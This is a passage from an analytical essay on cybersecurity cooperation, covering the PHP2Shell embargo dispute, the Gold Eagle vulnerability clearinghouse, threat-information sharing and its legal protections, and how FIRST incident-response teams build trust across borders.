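Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the fix in advance, but it published the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc defends the decision, saying that other companies in the group had confirmed attacks, much had already leaked, and the flaw was easy to find. He also says that the guidelines allow early release once attacks have begun, and that he told the group immediately.

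Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. He also said that Chainguard had not communicated with the PHP team. Barnes sides with him, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

Amazon's evidence partly supports each account. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone had tried the attack on October 17 from a connection that hid their identity. But Amazon couldn't tell whether that attempt or the later ones would have worked on a real system. The early release protected people who used Chainguard's copies, but it also let attackers study the fix before most other users could install it. Releasing early was probably a mistake, because the wait was short and most people couldn't benefit from it.

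The vendors could have avoided much of this dispute by agreeing in advance on what counted as an attack and who would decide. Even then, nobody could have ordered Chainguard to wait. Vendors could leave Chainguard out of the next embargo, but then its users would have no fix on the day of release.

### After the fix

Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attackers became much more active soon after the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

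Many systems had no official fix to install. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, which found that at least 758,000, about 15%, used versions that PHP no longer supports. Not all were necessarily vulnerable, but the networking company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

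Even so, the mass break-ins that people feared had largely not happened by the end of October, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). Coordination explains only part of this. Tsai links to an explanation by the computer scientist Steve Bagley that the attack depends on hitting the same "slot" on the server again. This is possible on a dedicated test machine, but on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. But the 25 servers that Dream identified included some in a US government-affiliated environment, so the danger was real. In November, a new flaw reopened the same path for attackers, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

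In 2008, many vendors secretly prepared a joint fix for a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky had found in the Domain Name System. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) sees the same conditions now and expects many more joint disclosures as people use AI to examine the same widely shared code.

### Gold Eagle

On July 14, 2026, the US government launched its own response to the surge in reports, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It collects findings from government and industry, merges duplicates, decides which flaws are most urgent and coordinates repairs. Gold Eagle follows from a June executive order but relies on the agencies' existing powers and money, and it cannot order a company to fix anything.

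CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department take part in Gold Eagle, along with free software organizations and infrastructure companies that the White House did not name. Anthropic was also expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive reports. Muncaster says Gold Eagle probably builds on VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon for reporting flaws.

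In August, CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle, a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps check whether they are valid, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). PHP2Shell should have been an early test, since three teams had reported the same cause within two weeks. But Greig writes that the PHP Foundation coordinated the disclosure, and does not mention Gold Eagle. The tool may still have been involved, but this suggests its role was small.

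Most critics doubt that duplicate reports are the main problem. Jacob Krell, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Muncaster that security teams already had more repairs to make than they could finish before AI added to the list. If a company receives 120 valid findings a month and can fix 100, its backlog grows by 20 a month, however well the findings are sorted. Sorting still helps because the company can leave the least dangerous 20 for later. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, similarly called the government's promises overblown but expected some help with priorities.

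Muncaster's critics are executives at companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in saying that a free government program won't be enough. But Krell also points out that CISA keeps a list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers have already used, and that federal agencies are missing the mandatory deadlines for fixing them. This weakens the case for giving Gold Eagle the power to issue orders, because orders can set priorities but don't supply the engineers or time for repairs.

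### One hub or several

Duplication does the most harm in naming. If two catalogs number the same flaw separately, defenders may fix it twice or, worse, assume a warning about one number doesn't concern them because they have dealt with the other. GCVE and the European database reduce this risk by keeping CVE numbers, but any flaw that receives only a new number will have to be matched to entries in other catalogs later.

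Duplicate copies of public records are much less of a problem. Storing the list in several countries costs little compared with losing access to it. The staff who check records, train new issuers and settle disputes are harder to duplicate.

Secret reports, by contrast, should be shared with few organizations, because each one that holds details of an unfixed flaw could leak them. Putting all the reports in one clearinghouse would reduce the number of holders, but a single break-in could then give an attacker flaws in hundreds of products. It would be safer for each maintainer to keep the details and tell the clearinghouse only enough to recognize duplicates. Even that much could help an attacker, since Chainguard needed only a hint to work out a flaw.

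The 2025 crisis arose because funding for the CVE list depended on a single contract. Several governments and companies could fund the list together, so that losing one contract would not stop the work, and they could all keep using the same numbering system. However, the list is a public good, and each sponsor would be tempted to let the others pay. The United States has so far paid for a service that everyone uses, much as Varian's model predicts for the actor with the most at stake.

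## Monitoring threats by sharing information

The CVE list covers flaws that attackers could use, but defenders also need to know what attackers are doing. Valencia's farmers could watch each other from the canal bank, but attackers hide, and each defender sees only a fragment of what they do. Suppose someone buys a list of stolen passwords and tries one at each of 20 hospitals. Each hospital sees a single failed login, as it would if a nurse mistyped a password. Only someone able to compare all 20 records would notice that the same computer made every attempt.

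### What defenders share

Defenders mostly share three kinds of information.

| Kind | Example from a hospital | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The internet address of the server that received the stolen files | Often days, because the attacker can rent another server |
| Attack method | The intruders email a fake invoice, then delete the backups before locking the files | Often months or years, because the attacker has to learn a new way of working |
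| Incident report | When the break-in began, which systems failed and what the recovery cost | Years, mostly for planning |

Indicators are the easiest to share because a computer can act on them without human help. They are also the easiest for an attacker to replace, as the security analyst David Bianco pointed out in 2013. Descriptions of attack methods are more valuable, but someone has to read them and work out what to look for.

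Many firms share threat information through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, which serves one sector. A US presidential directive called for such centers in 1998, and banks set up the first one the next year. A hospital that finds a malicious file can send it to the analysts at its ISAC. They check the file, compare it with what other members have reported, and warn the other members without naming the hospital. A color from the Traffic Light Protocol usually shows how widely members may share the warning.

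An automated feed requires little human work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run one called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. A participant's computer sends an indicator, such as a suspicious internet address, to CISA's server in a standard format. The server passes it to the other participants without naming the sender, unless the sender agrees to be named. A hospital's firewall can then block the address before anyone has read the warning. But mistakes spread just as fast. If someone reports an address that thousands of harmless websites also use, automatic blocking cuts off all of them.

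The speed of sharing matters a lot. Suppose an attacker works through 20 hospitals one after another, and each has a 25% chance of noticing him. If the hospitals never share warnings, he attacks all 20. If every hospital that notices him sends a warning that the others can use at once, he reaches about four on average. If only half of the hospitals share, he reaches about seven. But if he can attack ten more hospitals before a warning takes effect, he reaches about 14 even when everyone shares. AI makes this last case more likely because it speeds up attacks.

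### Why firms keep quiet

A company that reports a break-in may be giving customers evidence to sue it for carelessness and regulators evidence to fine it. Sharing files that contain customers' personal data might itself break a privacy law. News of the break-in could also drive away customers and investors, a serious worry given the losses in share value that Shackelford cites.

Companies in the same sector are usually competitors, so their lawyers also worry about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to coordinate on things like prices. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them by stating that properly designed information sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, but this couldn't stop a private company from suing.

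Defenders also have a good security reason to share little. Once attackers learn that defenders know about a server, they abandon it, and investigators who were watching it lose the trail. A feed with hundreds of recipients is hard to keep from attackers. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes a June 2026 case of an attacker learning from defenders. The attacker had several AI agents search published security research for new attack techniques and then test malicious code against different security products. Defenders still have to publish research, because they learn from it too, but they can't assume that attackers will be slow to read it.

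### The economics of sharing

Even without lawsuits or leaks, firms would be tempted to free ride. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analyzed the problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). A firm that learns from others can reach the same security for less money, so sharing can benefit everyone. But a firm receives other firms' information whether or not it shares its own, so it has no reason to share.

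Suppose two firms each need 100 units of knowledge about attacks, and each unit costs 1 to discover. A firm that shares passes on half of what it discovers, at a cost of 5 in staff time and legal risk. Each firm's total cost is what it spends on discovery, plus 5 if it shares.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Both share | 72 each |
| Only one shares | 105 for the firm that shares, 50 for the other |
| Neither shares | 100 each |

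The firms face the same problem as the herders in Hardin's pasture. Each firm saves money by withholding information, whatever the other does (it pays 50 instead of 72 if the other shares, and 100 instead of 105 if the other withholds). Both therefore withhold and pay 100, although each would pay only 72 if both shared.

In this example the firms always end up equally secure. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model, firms choose how much security to buy, and sharing information leads them to spend less on it. They may end up more or less secure, depending on the circumstances.

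Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modeled firms that compete for customers and found that sharing information and spending on security encourage each other. Sharing was most valuable for large firms and in highly competitive industries. The second result is a little surprising, since one would expect close competitors to be the most reluctant to help each other.

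The two models differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about information. A warning to block a specific address can replace a firm's own work, while a description of an attack method may be useless to a firm that hasn't bought the tools to detect it. Both effects probably occur, though neither model shows how large the effects are in practice. Both models imply that firms left to themselves may share too little.

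One solution is to require members to contribute information. The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange information about attacks, requires each member to share a minimum amount. This follows Elinor Ostrom's principle that benefits should match contributions, and it suits companies whose business is finding attacks better than it suits a small clinic. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), by contrast, lets participants receive its feed without contributing.

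### What happened to the government's feed

AIS had trouble keeping participants and data suppliers. According to a 2024 audit quoted in The Record, by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. The inspector general partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations that supply data.

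The average participant was therefore sharing about 84% less, so the loss of members explains only a small part of the fall. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA partly blamed a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the partner had security concerns about moving information from its system into AIS. Hundreds of organizations had joined the feed, but it depended heavily on one supplier, much as the CVE list depended on one contract.

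It is less clear how much protection the participants lost. The inspector general's earlier review covered 2019 and 2020, when participation and volume were both rising, and found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. If most of the indicators were of little use, losing them did little harm. The number of indicators is a poor measure of protection, because a million stale addresses may protect a hospital less than one good description of how the attackers work. The 2024 audit also criticized CISA for not determining what the program cost, which makes it hard to judge whether the feed was worth the money.

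### How little the feeds overlap

Companies also sell threat feeds, but feeds from different vendors tend to have little overlap. Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors in *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020). For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. In 2019, Vector Guo Li and colleagues found little overlap among most of the dozens of public and commercial feeds they compared.

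A small overlap between threat feeds suggests that each one misses nearly all threats. If two vendors search independently and one finds only 3% of the threats the other found, it has probably found about 3% of all threats. A customer who bought both feeds would then get about 6%. The true coverage may be better, because vendors with customers in different countries see different attacks. Still, a defender cannot assume that one feed, however expensive, gives a full picture.

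This is a good reason to pool information from many sources rather than have a single controller rely on one feed, but it also suggests that pooling works poorly now. But customers seem to mind less than one might expect. In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that security staff cared more about saving their analysts' time than about catching as many threats as possible.

### The legal shield

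An ISAC can have its members sign a confidentiality agreement, but the agreement doesn't bind a customer who sues or a rival who brings an antitrust case. Companies needed a law to protect them from such lawsuits, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015. People call the act CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA.

The Act protects companies that share threat indicators with the federal government or each other. Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows, and the sharing doesn't count as an antitrust violation. The public can't use freedom of information laws to obtain what a company has given the government. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act doesn't protect a careless company from lawsuits over a break-in.

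Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it did so at the end of September 2025. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), signed four days earlier, found that CISA was meeting the Act's requirements but had no final plan for AIS after the Act expired.

The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Each time, Congress renewed them for only a few months. A third extension, in a September 2026 funding bill, keeps them in force until December 11, 2026.

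Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants any long-term renewal to forbid officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senator Gary Peters, the committee's leading Democrat, has proposed extending the Act through September 2035 without changes.

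DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups asked Congress in November to include a long extension in the annual defense bill. In July, the House had passed a version of that bill with an extension through 2035, but the Senate's version failed a procedural vote the same month. By late November, Congress hadn't agreed on any extension beyond December 11.

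### Whether sharing needs the shield

Voluntary sharing relied on protection that only Congress could give, because no ISAC, company or state government can grant an exemption from federal antitrust law. One committee chairman could therefore hold up the renewal over a dispute about social media, even though it mattered to hospitals, banks and power companies across the country.

But the lapses seem to have done little visible damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing or planned to do more of it. Banks shared information through their ISAC for 16 years before the Act existed. Companies that already trust each other can evidently manage without the Act's legal protection, at least for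 a while.

This doesn't prove that the Act is unnecessary. One lapse lasted six weeks and the other three days, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal both times. Daniel's members are also security companies, which are unusually willing to share because it's their business. A lapse would deter organizations like a hospital whose lawyers have never approved sharing, and the warnings that hospital didn't send would be hard to count. The most likely harm from a lapse is that the network stops growing.

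### Sharing information about AI attacks

Several experts consulted for the GAO report, published on November 20, 2026, named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI. GAO reviewed research, interviewed specialists and held a meeting of experts over several days. Its 16 policy options include improving the sharing of threat information and aligning cybersecurity requirements. The evidence that sharing is insufficient is expert opinion and doesn't measure how much information companies withhold.

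Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts thought uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The 2015 Act also predates generative AI, so companies may be unsure which reports about AI it covers. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what companies need, but he would add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers. AI developers can see some attacks that their customers can't, and they have also begun to share information with each other.

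Reporting requirements are a particular problem for polycentric governance. A bank that suffers an AI-powered attack may have to fill in different forms for several regulators while its staff are still trying to stop it. The regulators can agree on one form and still remain independent.

Government could also require companies to report attacks. On November 12, an American AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2022 law already calls for compulsory reports from critical infrastructure, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which the White House was still reviewing in November 2026. Compulsory reports would reveal attacks that companies now hide, but they would be much less useful as warnings. The law gives companies 72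 hours to report a serious incident, and by then an attacker could have moved on to the other 19 hospitals.

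## How incident response teams cooperate through FIRST

Warnings help hospitals that an attacker hasn't reached yet, but a hospital already under attack often needs someone else to act, such as a hosting company abroad that can switch off the server receiving its stolen files. The hospital can't order that company to act, and usually its government can't either. Incident response teams, which handle security incidents for a defined set of users, have spent more than 35 years learning how to get this kind of help by asking for it.

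### From the Morris worm to FIRST

On November 2, 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, which was still mainly a research network. Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote it, had meant it as a harmless experiment, but it made thousands of computers too busy to do their normal work. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists across the United States worked around the clock for two days to stop the program. They mostly relied on colleagues they already knew. Even so, they sometimes wondered whether a fix was really another virus, or whether the person on the phone was really at MIT.

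DARPA, the US military research agency that sponsored the internet, set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University as a single trusted contact that anyone could reach at any hour, including victims who had no personal contacts to call. The Defense Department announced it on December 6, and the first call came that night. By the end of the first week, its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work there part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience in computer security. They took down the details and passed them to experts, so callers had to trust the center rather than a person they knew.

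Under its charter, CERT/CC was meant to be one of multiple response teams, each looking after its own network. The need for these teams to talk to each other became clear in late 1989, when scientists at several sites separately analyzed a worm on a different network. Small errors kept them from noticing that they all had the same worm.

CERT/CC and ten other teams formed an association in 1990. Nine of the 11 founding members were US government agencies. The association was called the "CERT System", which made CERT/CC sound like its center, and in 1992 the members renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST. When the US government publicly announced FIRST the next year, five of its 21 teams were European and the rest were American.

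### Where teams get their authority

An incident response team typically runs a hotline, decides which reports are most urgent and coordinates the response. Carnegie Mellon University's *Creating and Managing CSIRTs* (2004) taught new managers about all three tasks. A team's authority to give orders depends on who set it up.

| Kind of team | Whom it serves | Source of authority | What it can usually do without asking |
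|---|---|---|---|
| National | Organizations in one country | A law, a ministry or general acceptance | Warn and advise, and sometimes give orders to government agencies |
| Company | One company's staff and systems | The company's managers | Disconnect the company's own machines |
| Product | Users of a company's products | Control of the product's code | Write and publish a fix |
| Academic | Universities on a research network | The universities or the network's operator | Advise, and sometimes cut off a connection |

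National teams have very different origins. In Japan, engineers turned their working group into a nonprofit in 1996, with recognition and money from a ministry. South Korea's national team began the same year inside a new government agency. In Australia, three universities asked their government to fund a team in 1992. The government refused, so they started one on a tiny budget the following March. AusCERT (2017) says they first asked existing teams what a new team would need. The team soon served the whole country.

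### A request across a border

In 1991, two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA told both CERT/CC and the computing center that ran Denmark's research network. CERT/CC and the Danish police helped the computing center track down the hackers, who were caught. The Danish network set up its own response team that summer, which had joined FIRST by 1993.

A request today might go like this if a Canadian hospital found its patient files going to a rented server in Denmark:

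1. The hospital's staff disconnect the affected machines and save the records showing the server's address and the times of the transfers.
2. They call Canada's national team, which checks whether anyone else has reported that address.
3. The Canadian team finds its Danish counterpart through FIRST and sends it the evidence in an encrypted message.
4. The Danish team works out which company rents out the server and passes on the request.
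5. The company checks the evidence, suspends its customer and keeps a copy of the server's disk in case the police want it.
6. The Danish team reports back. The hospital removes the intruder's software, changes its passwords and restores its files, while the Canadian team warns other hospitals.

Nobody in this chain can give an order across the border. The Canadian team can't command the Danish one, and the Danish team may have no power over the hosting company. The company can cut off its customer because the customer accepted its terms of service. A Danish court could force the company to hand over data, but Canadian prosecutors would have to ask Denmark for help, which can take months.

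One slow organization delays a whole chain of requests. If four organizations must act in turn, and each responds within an hour 90% of the time, all four will do so 66% of the time. If each responds that quickly only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 24%.

Teams usually help because they'll need help themselves later, much like farmers sharing a canal. Sometimes they are also under pressure to help. When hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites in 1992, the universities had a strong reason to stop them, because NASA was paying part of the cost of Australia's network connection and might have withdrawn the money.

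An unknown team has a harder time getting help from others. In 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and government offices with traffic from computers in many countries. Estonia's small national team needed network operators abroad to block that traffic, but many of the operators had never dealt with the team. Well-known internet engineers in Tallinn for a conference vouched for the team, and the operators then acted on its requests. Schmidt (2014) studied incident response as a form of peer production, in which people contribute voluntarily, as they do to open-source software.

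### How FIRST makes trust between strangers

FIRST tries to have members vouch for new teams before an emergency. Under its 1992 rules, an existing member had to nominate a new team, and at least two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it. The candidate had to explain whom it served, how to reach it and how it kept messages secure. By 1998 it also had to supply a public encryption key, which lets other teams check that its replies are genuine and send it messages that only it can read. FIRST later required a second sponsor and a site visit, in which a sponsor checks how the team handles incidents and protects confidential information.

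FIRST's admission rule applies Elinor Ostrom's principle of clear boundaries to defenders. Its drawback is that a new team has to know existing members before it can join an organization meant to introduce it to them. The first teams from South Korea and Japan joined only in 1998, and the first African teams in 2010.

Members also build trust by meeting in person. FIRST holds an annual conference and smaller technical meetings, many of them closed to the public so that people can speak more freely. Ken van Wyk, who organized the first of the smaller meetings, told Slayton and Clarke that trust grew slowly over dinner afterward. When European teams later ran a two-day training course, participants wanted more time to get to know each other, so the organizers added a social event. In *Message from the Chair* (2026), FIRST's chair, Olivier Caleff, still defends the expense of meeting in person.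 But teams that can't afford to travel miss out, and most people who come to a meeting live nearby.

FIRST also maintains two common tools that need less personal trust. One is the Traffic Light Protocol, which has four main labels:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organization and among its clients |
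| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A stricter version of the amber label excludes clients. In 2026, a FIRST working group published optional examples of how to use the labels in different situations (FIRST, 2026). The labels depend on goodwill, since a red label can't stop anyone from forwarding a message. They are still useful because many leaks come from people who didn't know that something was confidential, and a member who ignores a label may receive less information in the future.

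The other tool is the severity score for software flaws. It breaks the question of how bad a flaw is into narrower ones, such as whether an attacker needs a password or has to trick someone into clicking a link, so two teams that have never met can rank the same flaw in much the same way. The basic score doesn't include how important the affected machine is to its owner, so a hospital still has to decide whether to fix its payroll system or its X-ray machines first.

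### One coordinator or many

In 1999, Moira West-Brown and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, two leaders in incident response, considered how a worldwide response system should be organized. They thought a single organization was unlikely to win every country's trust, so they recommended coordinating teams at several scales.

From 1997, European teams tried having one coordinator, a pilot project called EuroCERT. It passed messages between national teams and tried to give them an overall picture of attacks. Some teams found it too top-down and complained that it competed with their own work. They also disagreed about whether it should relay messages or help fix incidents. It closed in September 1999 as its funding was running out.

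The teams replaced it with a smaller service, Trusted Introducer, which lists known teams and, for a fee, checks whether a team follows good practice. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. The teams evidently wanted someone to check members' credentials but not to run their response. The earlier service was a short pilot with little money, so its replacement is weak evidence against a well-funded coordinator. The European Union has since created an official network of national response teams.

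Teams in Asia and the Pacific made different choices when they founded their own association, APCERT, in 2003. Because its members ranged from rich to poor, it charged no fees, and a new team could join if the steering committee raised no objection within seven days. Unlike the European teams, its members kept working together on live incidents, partly because they needed to translate for each other.

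Australia and Japan also asked their trading partners in 2003 to pay for new teams in poorer countries, arguing that attackers target the weakest defenses. The next year, teams from Australia, Singapore and Malaysia trained people from eight Southeast Asian countries, partly funded by Australian aid. This was a small real-life version of the deal in which 19 firms pay to improve the clinic's defenses.

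### Size and self-government

FIRST had more than 834 teams in 113 countries in 2025, after growing 8% that year. In 1996 it had 59 teams, 42 of them American. This growth shows that teams find membership worthwhile, but not that members stop more attacks.

Members elect a board and vote on changes to the bylaws, as Ostrom's principle about rule-making recommends. At the general meeting in June 2026, they approved two of three amendments. One separated the jobs of chief financial officer and treasurer, and the other renamed a class of members. The third would have cut the board from ten seats to nine and lengthened terms to three years, but fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

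Carlos Alvarez, who reported on the vote for FIRST, then surveyed the members about how the board handles such proposals. The 55 people who answered wanted a clearer explanation, a written transition plan and more time before voting, but such a small group may not represent the rest. A two-thirds rule did little harm here, since FIRST can work with a ten-person board. A similar rule for emergencies would be much riskier, as PHP's developers learned when they failed to agree on a fix.

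### Whether warnings lead to repairs

National teams spend much of their time passing on warnings about insecure machines. Experiments have mostly found them less effective at this than expected, even though they know the local companies and an owner may take them more seriously than an unknown researcher.

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned thousands of parties about security problems in their networks, such as industrial equipment that strangers could reach over the internet. They sent some warnings to the contacts listed for each network, sent others through response teams, and gave a control group no warning. They then checked for several weeks which machines the owners had fixed.

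Writing directly to the listed contacts, with all the details in the message, was the most effective approach. Going through national teams was less effective. Even with direct messages, most recipients did nothing, those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and reminders made no difference.

Many warnings about vulnerable websites never reach anyone. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, 2016) lists the routes to a website's owner, from contact forms and hosting companies to national teams and FIRST itself. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, but recipients received only 2,064 of them, or 5.8%. When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only about 2% of the reports led to a fix in this way. After a month, 74.5% of the web applications were still exploitable, and the websites the researchers had tried to warn did only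 slightly better than a control group.

Delivery therefore seems to be the main obstacle, although owners who are easy to reach may also be more careful in general. Better ways to reach owners have been hard to find. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, followed up with more than 24,000 domains and also tried phone calls and social media. Many emails had failed because of spam filters and distrust, but the other channels didn't look more promising. Cetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Make Notifications Great Again*, also found that getting the right contact details was a serious problem, but the owners they reached were more likely to fix their systems.

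Warnings work better when the danger is well known. In 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed operators whose servers still had Heartbleed, a flaw then in the news worldwide. About a week later, 39.5% had started fixing their servers, compared with 26.8% of operators who had not yet been warned. Internet providers can also restrict a customer's connection until the customer fixes the problem. These quarantines have worked better than emails, but only the customer's own provider can impose one.

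These experiments show that sending a warning through a national team isn't enough by itself. They are less informative about FIRST's main purpose, because they mostly involved strangers who had no attack to deal with. A team that calls a colleague about stolen files is much more likely to get an answer. The weak point is the last step, from the team to the machine's owner, and FIRST membership doesn't solve that. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts for many affected parties as a challenge.

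### When governments take over the national team

A national team needs money and recognition from its own government, but it also needs the trust of foreign teams, who may not trust that government. The two needs conflict when the team becomes part of an intelligence agency. Britain's national team joined a new center within GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, in 2016. Australia's government created its own national team in 2010, taking over a role that the universities' team had filled. It moved the national team into the Australian Signals Directorate in 2018.

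An incident response team can benefit from being part of an intelligence agency, which knows a lot about foreign attackers and employs skilled people whom a small nonprofit couldn't afford. However, intelligence agencies also break into foreign computers, so a team abroad that reports an unfixed flaw can't be sure whether the agency will help fix it or use it.

China is a more worrying case. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with China's national response team, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Foreign researchers therefore have good reason to be careful about what they send the team, even if its staff sincerely want to fix the flaws.

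A nonprofit response team like Japan's has some distance from intelligence agencies, but a ministry that provides most of its funding can still influence it. Several sources of income would probably protect a team's independence better than its legal form does.

### Suspensions

Governments can also affect cooperation through the law that governs FIRST, an American nonprofit. In 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, after the US government restricted exports to the company. Carriers in many countries used Huawei equipment, and Huawei's product team was the one that could repair flaws in it, so the suspension also made it harder to help those carriers.

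In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian teams, including one from the security company Kaspersky. The Kaspersky team argued in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision undermined trust and that experts should cooperate impartially across borders.

Members had reasons to want the suspension. A warning about a weakness in a Ukrainian power company would be very valuable to the Russian military, and a Russian team might be unable to refuse to hand it over. Government sanctions also made it legally risky for an American organization to keep serving Russian members. But Kaspersky's point about trust is serious, because Ostrom's graduated sanctions punish people for breaking the group's rules, while these suspensions depended on where a team came from, so no team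 could have avoided suspension by behaving well.

The practical harm from the suspensions is hard to estimate. Suspended teams could still answer emails, and people who already knew each other may have stayed in touch. But criminals continued to operate from Russia, and defenders lost an official way to ask for help there.

FIRST's members make their own decisions, yet one country's law can determine who belongs. Moving FIRST to Switzerland would transfer this power to another government. Regional groups offer some protection, because a team that loses its place in one association may still have contacts through another. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise in 2004, when patriotic hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks.

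### The UN norm on response teams

In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. One norm says that a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized response teams or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. The UN General Assembly called on all countries to follow the group's report.

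The norm protects response teams from attack and bars states from using them to attack others. The two parts depend on each other, in the same way that armies are supposed to spare medics who don't fight. A government has some reason to keep its response team out of hacking operations, since a team that attacks others has a poor claim to protection. But no one enforces the norm, and each state decides which of its teams are "authorized". The norm is also hard to apply when a response team belongs to an intelligence agency, because a foreign spy who breaks into that agency may say that the response team was never the target.

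### When attacks outrun consultation

In March 1999, the Melissa virus spread around the world faster than any virus before it. FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarize them. Communication has improved greatly since then, but people still have to read a request, decide whether they believe it and find someone with the power to act.

AI leaves incident response teams less time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that, as attackers adopt AI, security teams that rely heavily on manual work can struggle to decide which risks to tackle first. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who think teams will have to change their structure to handle the workload. In a 2025 policy brief on AI, FIRST more cautiously described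 the effects on its members' work as uncertain but potentially transformative.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defenders could also use AI to detect attacks, respond and recover at machine speed, if governments and companies act quickly to make the tools widely available. This would help most inside a single organization, where one manager can authorize a program to disconnect a laptop. It would help the Canadian hospital less, because its request has to pass through organizations with different rules and bosses.

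Response teams have had trouble automating their exchanges. In the early 2000s, European teams developed a common format so that computers could process incident reports, but it gained a great many options as more people contributed. A pilot project exchanged some data automatically, but only after the participating teams had agreed exactly how to fill in the reports. According to Slayton and Clarke, most sharing remained slow and depended on trust between teams.

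Faster cooperation therefore requires more agreement in advance. Teams could decide which requests a computer may carry out immediately, with a person checking afterward. Whether that's sensible depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If an hour of theft does ten times as much harm as an hour of wrongly blocking a server, blocking first is worthwhile when the report is more than 9% likely to be right. If the server supports patients' monitors and an hour's interruption does nine times as much harm as an hour of theft, the report should be at least 90% likely to be right. Short blocks that expire automatically would limit the harm in either case.

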